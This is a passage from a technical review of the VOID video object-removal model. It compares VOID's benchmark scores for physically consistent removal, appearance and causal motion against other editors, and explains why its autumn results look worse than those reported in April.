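The sums include only objects whose motion or presence the edit should change. A perfect edit scores 1 and an unedited clip scores 0. A negative score means that the edit took the objects further from the correct result. The removal results were:

| Method | Physical Edit Score | Trajectory error (pixels) | Outline IoU | PSNR (dB) |
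|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPhysEdit | 0.633 | 53.0 | 0.496 | 26.31 |
| VOID | 0.394 | 84.1 | 0.314 | 29.22 |
| MiniMax H3 | 0.383 | 96.2 | 0.361 | 25.23 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 0.290 | 106.8 | 0.245 | 27.86 |
| Unedited clip | 0.000 | 140.5 | 0.317 | 29.86 |
| VACE | −0.001 | 140.7 | 0.307 | 12.34 |
| Ditto | −0.041 | 154.0 | 0.255 | 21.13 |

VOID came second, just ahead of MiniMax H3 and well ahead of Seedance 2.5, two commercial editors from July 2026. This is a respectable result for a small model from April, although those editors had to find the object from a written instruction.

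VOID's results in the other columns are less encouraging. It had the best PSNR of the six methods, but the unedited clip scored higher than all of them. When most of the picture in a short clip should stay the same, the unedited clip already matches most of the reference. This may also partly explain VOID's PSNR lead in April, since Motamed and colleagues' table had no row for unedited clips.

VOID's outline IoU was also slightly lower than the unedited clip's. This is odd, because the unedited clip scores zero for an object that should be gone, so VOID should have gained by erasing it. Perhaps the remaining objects were mostly in the wrong places, or the tracking program sometimes followed the wrong thing after the object disappeared.

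The Fudan team separately scored objects that an edit affects only indirectly, such as a ball that no longer gets hit. Across all types of edit, VideoPhysEdit scored 0.276 on these objects, and the four general editors scored between −0.198 and −0.045. VOID has no such score, so its 0.394 could come from moving the other objects correctly, erasing the target, or both.

### Four clips in which VOID kept the old motion

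The team's side-by-side examples suggest that erasing did much of the work. They compare VOID with the correct result, or with the expected one, in four removals:

| Removed object | What should happen | What VOID produced |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden block (simulated) | A basketball rolls on across the floor | Much of the motion from the original collision remains |
| Apple (simulated) | A football stays where it is | Much of the motion from the original collision remains |
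| Yellow ball (real) | A blue ball keeps moving right | The blue ball still reverses direction |
| Large ball beside a ruler (real) | A small ball stays at rest | The small ball still moves |

VOID erased the object every time. The failure with the blue ball is the most surprising, because the clip is almost the same as the two-ball collision and VOID's training included many simulated collisions. If VOID had learned anything general from them, that knowledge should have helped here.

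But the mask could have caused the error. For the two real clips, the team used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, to predict what the removal would affect. If the model left the blue ball off its list, VOID would have copied the ball's old motion as instructed. The team also picked these clips to show where its own method does better, so the clips don't indicate how often VOID fails.

### What the simulator can't handle

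VideoPhysEdit could not attempt most of VOID's own examples. It assumes a fixed camera, flat surfaces, and rigid objects that it can treat as spheres or boxes. It cannot represent a guitarist, a dented pillow or a balloon on a string.

It can also fail on scenes that seem to suit it. In a bowling scene, it treated several pins as one object and fitted a single box around them. In a row of dominoes, the tiles looked so alike that it couldn't match enough points between views, and it gave one tile the wrong angle and size. Motamed and colleagues introduced VOID with this kind of domino scene.

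VideoPhysEdit produced no valid video for two of the 20 scenes, covering 13 edits. The team entered the unedited clips instead, which was fair. Excluding those 13 edits would have raised its average over all types of edit from 0.376 to 0.418.

A simulator follows the laws of motion exactly, but that helps only if it starts from the right scene. In a chain of collisions, a small error in the timing of one impact changes an object's speed and makes every later position wrong. In one such scene, the estimated positions matched the original outlines with an IoU of 0.914, but the best simulation reached only 0.192.

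The process is also slow. On average, rebuilding a scene takes about 8 minutes and each edit takes another 11 or 12, so a first edit to a four-second clip takes nearly 20 minutes. The final step needs 39 gibibytes of graphics memory, about as much as Motamed and colleagues recommend for VOID.

### PhyCoVE: water, cushions and toy cars

In November, Yue and colleagues published PhyCoVE, the Fudan team's second benchmark, which has 533 edits to 110 source videos. Most of the edits change a physical quantity, such as an object's mass or the flow from a tap. VOID can't make those edits, so it ran only on the 178 removals. Of these, 81 involve only rigid objects and 97 include something elastic or liquid. In one of the 97, a toy car rests on a float in water and should sink once the float is gone.

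For 157 of the removals, coding agents built a simulated scene, and people checked the design, the finished scene and the result of the edit. The other 21 use real footage. The researchers fixed a phone in place, filmed an event, removed the object and filmed the event again. They aligned the two recordings at a shared moment, usually when the moving object entered the picture. Two rolls of a real ball are never identical, so the second recording is only an approximate reference, but it shows what happens without the object.

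#### Counterfactual fidelity

Yue and colleagues score a clip by tracking each object and measuring, among other things, how far it ends up from its starting point, the length of its path and when it stops moving. They also measure the size of elastic objects and, at several moments, the area a liquid covers. They check whether an object that should have been removed is gone.

Counterfactual fidelity (CF) is the fraction of the required change that the edited clip reproduces. If a quantity $q$ has the value $q^{\text{src}}$ in the original, $q^{\text{tgt}}$ in the correct video and $q^{\text{gen}}$ in the edited one, then for a single number

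$$\text{CF}(q) = \frac{q^{\text{gen}} - q^{\text{src}}}{q^{\text{tgt}} - q^{\text{src}}}$$

For a quantity with a direction, such as displacement, the formula uses the part of the change in the correct direction. Suppose a ball stops at pixel 100 in the original and should stop at pixel 300. If it stops at 150 in the edited clip, it has made a quarter of the change and scores 0.25. If it overshoots to 400, the formula gives 1.5, and Yue and colleagues subtract the excess over 1 from a full score of 1, which leaves 0.5.

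Scores range from −1 to 1. An object that wrongly vanishes scores −1 on every measurement. If the object that should disappear is still there, none of its measurements can score above 0. A clip's CF is the average score over all quantities that differ clearly between the original and the correct video.

People checked every track by hand, since generated objects can deform, split in two or disappear. The measurements seem sound, because a recompressed copy of the correct video scored 0.960 and a recompressed copy of the original scored 0.004.

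### What erasing alone can earn

Both Fudan scores give credit for making the object disappear, so a clip with no new physics in it can get a middling result. In the two-ball collision, ball B starts at 2.2 metres and bounces back to 3.7 metres. Without ball A, it should roll on to 0.7 metres. Suppose an editor erases A but leaves B exactly as it was:

| Quantity | Original | Correct video | A erased, B unchanged | CF |
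|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A gone? | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| B's final displacement (m) | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Length of B's path (m) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Width of the area B crosses (m) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

The average is 0.25, even though B now bounces off nothing.

For the Physical Edit Score, B's error is zero until the collision at half a second and then grows by 3 metres every second. It averages 1 metre over the clip's 1.5 seconds. Suppose A is always 0.7 metres above the bottom of the picture, its nearest edge. The unedited clip then has a total error of 1.7 metres and the edited one has 1 metre, so

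$$\text{PES} = 1 - \frac{1.0}{0.7 + 1.0} \approx 0.41$$

VOID's actual averages were 0.297 on PhyCoVE's removals and 0.394 on PCVE-RigidBench's. Erasing alone could therefore explain both averages, though the close match is partly luck. If the shot were framed differently, A would be nearer to or further from the edge, and the Physical Edit Score would change for reasons unrelated to physics. If only one of B's quantities had changed, CF would have been 0.5.

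A CF near zero for B also doesn't mean its motion stayed the same. Suppose B stops at 1.7 metres, where the collision used to be. It scores 0.67 for displacement because it ended up further left, but its path is far too short, so it scores 0 for length and −1 for width. The average is −0.11, close to the score for leaving B's motion unchanged, although VOID would have changed it a great deal and got it wrong.

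### How much of the change VOID reproduced

The table shows each editor's CF on all the removals, then gives separate scores on the simulated ones for the removed object and for everything else. The judge is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which compared each result with the correct video and scored the edit from 1 to 5.

| Editor | CF, all removals | Judge's score | CF, removed object | CF, other objects |
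|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 0.354 | 3.05 | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Wan 3.0 | 0.354 | 3.11 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax H3 | 0.336 | 3.15 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| VOID | 0.297 | 2.90 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Kling 4.0 | 0.289 | 2.84 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| JoyAI-Video-Edit | 0.266 | 2.71 | 0.94 | −0.02 |
| Kiwi-Edit | 0.216 | 2.76 | 0.89 | −0.08 |
| OmniWeaving | −0.087 | 2.09 | 0.65 | −0.59 |

VOID beat all three open-source editors and Kling 4.0, but lost to the other three commercial editors. The judge's scores for VOID averaged 2.90, just below 3. A score of 3 means that the right object changed in the right way but with one substantial mismatch.

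The last column matters most for VOID because Motamed and colleagues built it to change what the other objects do. On average, VOID made 8% of the required change, which is among the best results in the table, but every editor scored close to zero or below. Although VOID was designed for physical interactions, it had no clear advantage over general editors that Yue and colleagues prompted with a sentence.

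The ranking by total CF is weak evidence of how well the models handle physics. VOID and Wan 3.0 have almost the same split on the simulated clips, so Wan's higher total must come from something else, such as the real clips or the number of quantities measured in each one.

In nine of the 178 cases, the object should disappear partway through the clip. VOID removed it too early in eight of them, which is unsurprising because it was trained to remove objects from the first frame onwards. Nine cases are too few to have lowered its average much.

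Yue and colleagues also had ten people compare pairs of the editors' results. CF ranked the seven general editors in the same order as these people did, except that it swapped the top two, whose results were nearly tied. The comparison excluded VOID because it can only remove objects.

VideoPhysEdit ran on ten of PhyCoVE's simpler edits, two of them removals. It averaged 0.675 on the removals, behind MiniMax H3 at 0.778, but did far better than the others on changes to mass, speed and bounciness. Two clips are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that a simulator always does best at removal.

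### Shadows and backgrounds

VOID did much better in a test of appearance. In September, *VOR-Bench* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open removal models, including VOID, which Ekin and colleagues did not include, on 150 pairs of videos. A third of the pairs came from a fixed camera, a third from rendering software and a third from a video generator.

The researchers trained a vision-language model on 3,299 edited videos that people had rated. It scores how completely the object disappears, how well the filled area blends in, and whether the result makes sense. On the test videos, the model's ranking of the ten methods had a correlation of 0.976 with the human ranking, compared with 0.382 for conventional measures such as PSNR.

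VOID came third with 4.22 out of 5, behind ROSE at 4.33 and EffectErase at 4.27. It had the best PSNR and LPIPS outside the masked area, meaning it changed the surroundings least, probably because of its quadmask.

Casper, the Generative Omnimatte model that VOID started from, scored 4.15. So the new training doesn't seem to have damaged VOID's inherited skill with shadows and backgrounds, and may have improved it slightly.

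The test hardly covers physical effects such as a guitar falling. The effects Huang and colleagues list are shadows, reflections and transparency. Their score for whether the result makes sense covers physical laws, but only for what the model puts in the removed object's place, so a guitar left hanging in the air beside that area might not lower the score.

### Do video generators follow this kind of change at all?

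VOID depends on what its base model has learned about how things move. In October, *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge in nine open models that turn a still image into a video. (This is not the Li who led DiffuEraser.) The nine did not include VOID, but they did include a version of CogVideoX-Fun, the family to which its base model belongs.

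The researchers built 50 simulated scenes in which one event leads to another, such as one collision causing a second. They then changed one object at a time by deleting it, moving it, resizing it or altering its mass. For both the original and the changed version of a scene, a model received the opening frame and a description and had to generate what happened next.

Li and colleagues compared the pairs of results in two ways. They measured whether motion appeared or disappeared where it should have, and all nine models scored low. Some generated nearly the same video for both scenes. They also measured whether motion that the change shouldn't affect stayed the same, and the best overlaps were only about 0.25 to 0.30, where 1 would be perfect. The models therefore tended to miss the consequences of a change and to alter unrelated motion.

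Li and colleagues asked a series of questions about whether the right events had happened in the right order. CogVideoX-Fun got the lowest score of the nine models, 0.095, compared with an average of 0.193.

This makes VOID's task look harder, but the comparison is loose. VOID is given the whole original clip, which shows how fast a ball is rolling before the collision, and it was trained further on simulated removals. The results do suggest that CogVideoX had to learn a good deal about cause and effect from that training, rather than just drawing on what it had learned before.

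#### Does it help to describe the outcome?

Li and colleagues also varied how much of the events the text described. The models averaged 0.193 on the questions about events when the text described only the starting scene, and 0.325 when it described the whole chain of events. A stricter measure of whether motion happens in the right place at the right time rose only from 0.043 to 0.067.

The Fudan team ran a similar test in *VideoPhysEdit*, using four edits to mass, friction or speed. They added a description of the expected motion to the instructions for four general editors, but the Physical Edit Scores didn't consistently improve. In one scene, Seedance 2.5's score fell from 0.205 to −0.015.

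Neither group tried this with VOID. If VOID responds the same way, the prompt "A lime falls on the table" could help make the lime fall without ensuring that it falls at the right speed or lands in the right place.

### Why the autumn results look worse than April's

In April, people preferred VOID to six other systems, most of which couldn't change an object's motion. The autumn tests compared it with newer systems and measured how far each object had moved, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

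Edits also score higher when the judge can't compare them with the correct result. GPT-6 Astra rated the general editors' PhyCoVE clips above 4 out of 5 for physical plausibility when it was given only the edited video. When it was also given the correct result, none of these editors averaged more than 2.20 across all types of edit.

Even so, an average of 8% is hard to reconcile with April's physics score of 3.66 out of 5, which implies that VOID got at least some of the consequences right in a typical clip. Several differences between the tests could have contributed to the gap.

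#### The clips

Most of VOID's training pairs show a person handling household objects, and the April clips include many people and animals that hold or push things. The Fudan benchmarks show objects and liquids instead, and the researchers cut every stretch with a visible hand from the real PhyCoVE recordings. So the benchmarks hardly tested the situation VOID was trained on most, an object falling when someone lets go.

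PhyCoVE's materials also put VOID at a disadvantage, because VOID's simulated collisions contain no liquids or soft bodies. But that can't be the whole explanation, because PCVE-RigidBench has only rigid objects, and VOID still kept the old motion in both examples the Fudan team showed from it.

#### The prompts and the masks

For PhyCoVE, Yue and colleagues wrote one sentence per clip describing the background of the original video, so VOID did not get the kind of hint that the lime prompt gives. This is a fairer test of what VOID can infer, but a harder one than a user who already knew the outcome would set.

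The difference in masks may matter more. Motamed and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, while Yue and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both to find the object to remove and to predict what else would change. A quadmask that misses an affected ball may do more harm than the coarse mask used in April, which allowed changes anywhere in the frame.

#### The settings

Yue and colleagues ran only the first pass, with 30 noise-removal steps instead of the 50 in the main code repository. The second pass would probably not have helped much, because it takes its motion from the first.

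The frame rate is a more interesting possible cause. PhyCoVE's clips run at 24 frames per second, twice the rate in the example settings for VOID's HUMOTO pairs, so VOID may have estimated objects' speeds incorrectly. Running the same clips at 12 frames per second would show whether the frame rate matters.

#### Who made the tests

The same Fudan group created the two motion benchmarks and VideoPhysEdit, a method that competes with VOID. The first benchmark suits VideoPhysEdit well because it has fixed cameras, rigid objects and correct answers from PyBullet, the simulator that VideoPhysEdit uses. VOID had some of the same advantage, as its Kubric pairs also came from PyBullet.

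The group seems to have tried to be fair. It counted its own failed scenes and published the PhyCoVE removal results in which MiniMax H3 had the higher average. It also gave low scores to all the editors, including several commercial ones, so it doesn't appear to have singled out VOID. Still, no independent group has repeated the motion tests.

PhyCoVE could at least settle the question of the masks. It records the position of every rigid and elastic object in each frame of the simulated clips, with and without the edit, so another team could draw exact quadmasks from them and rerun VOID.
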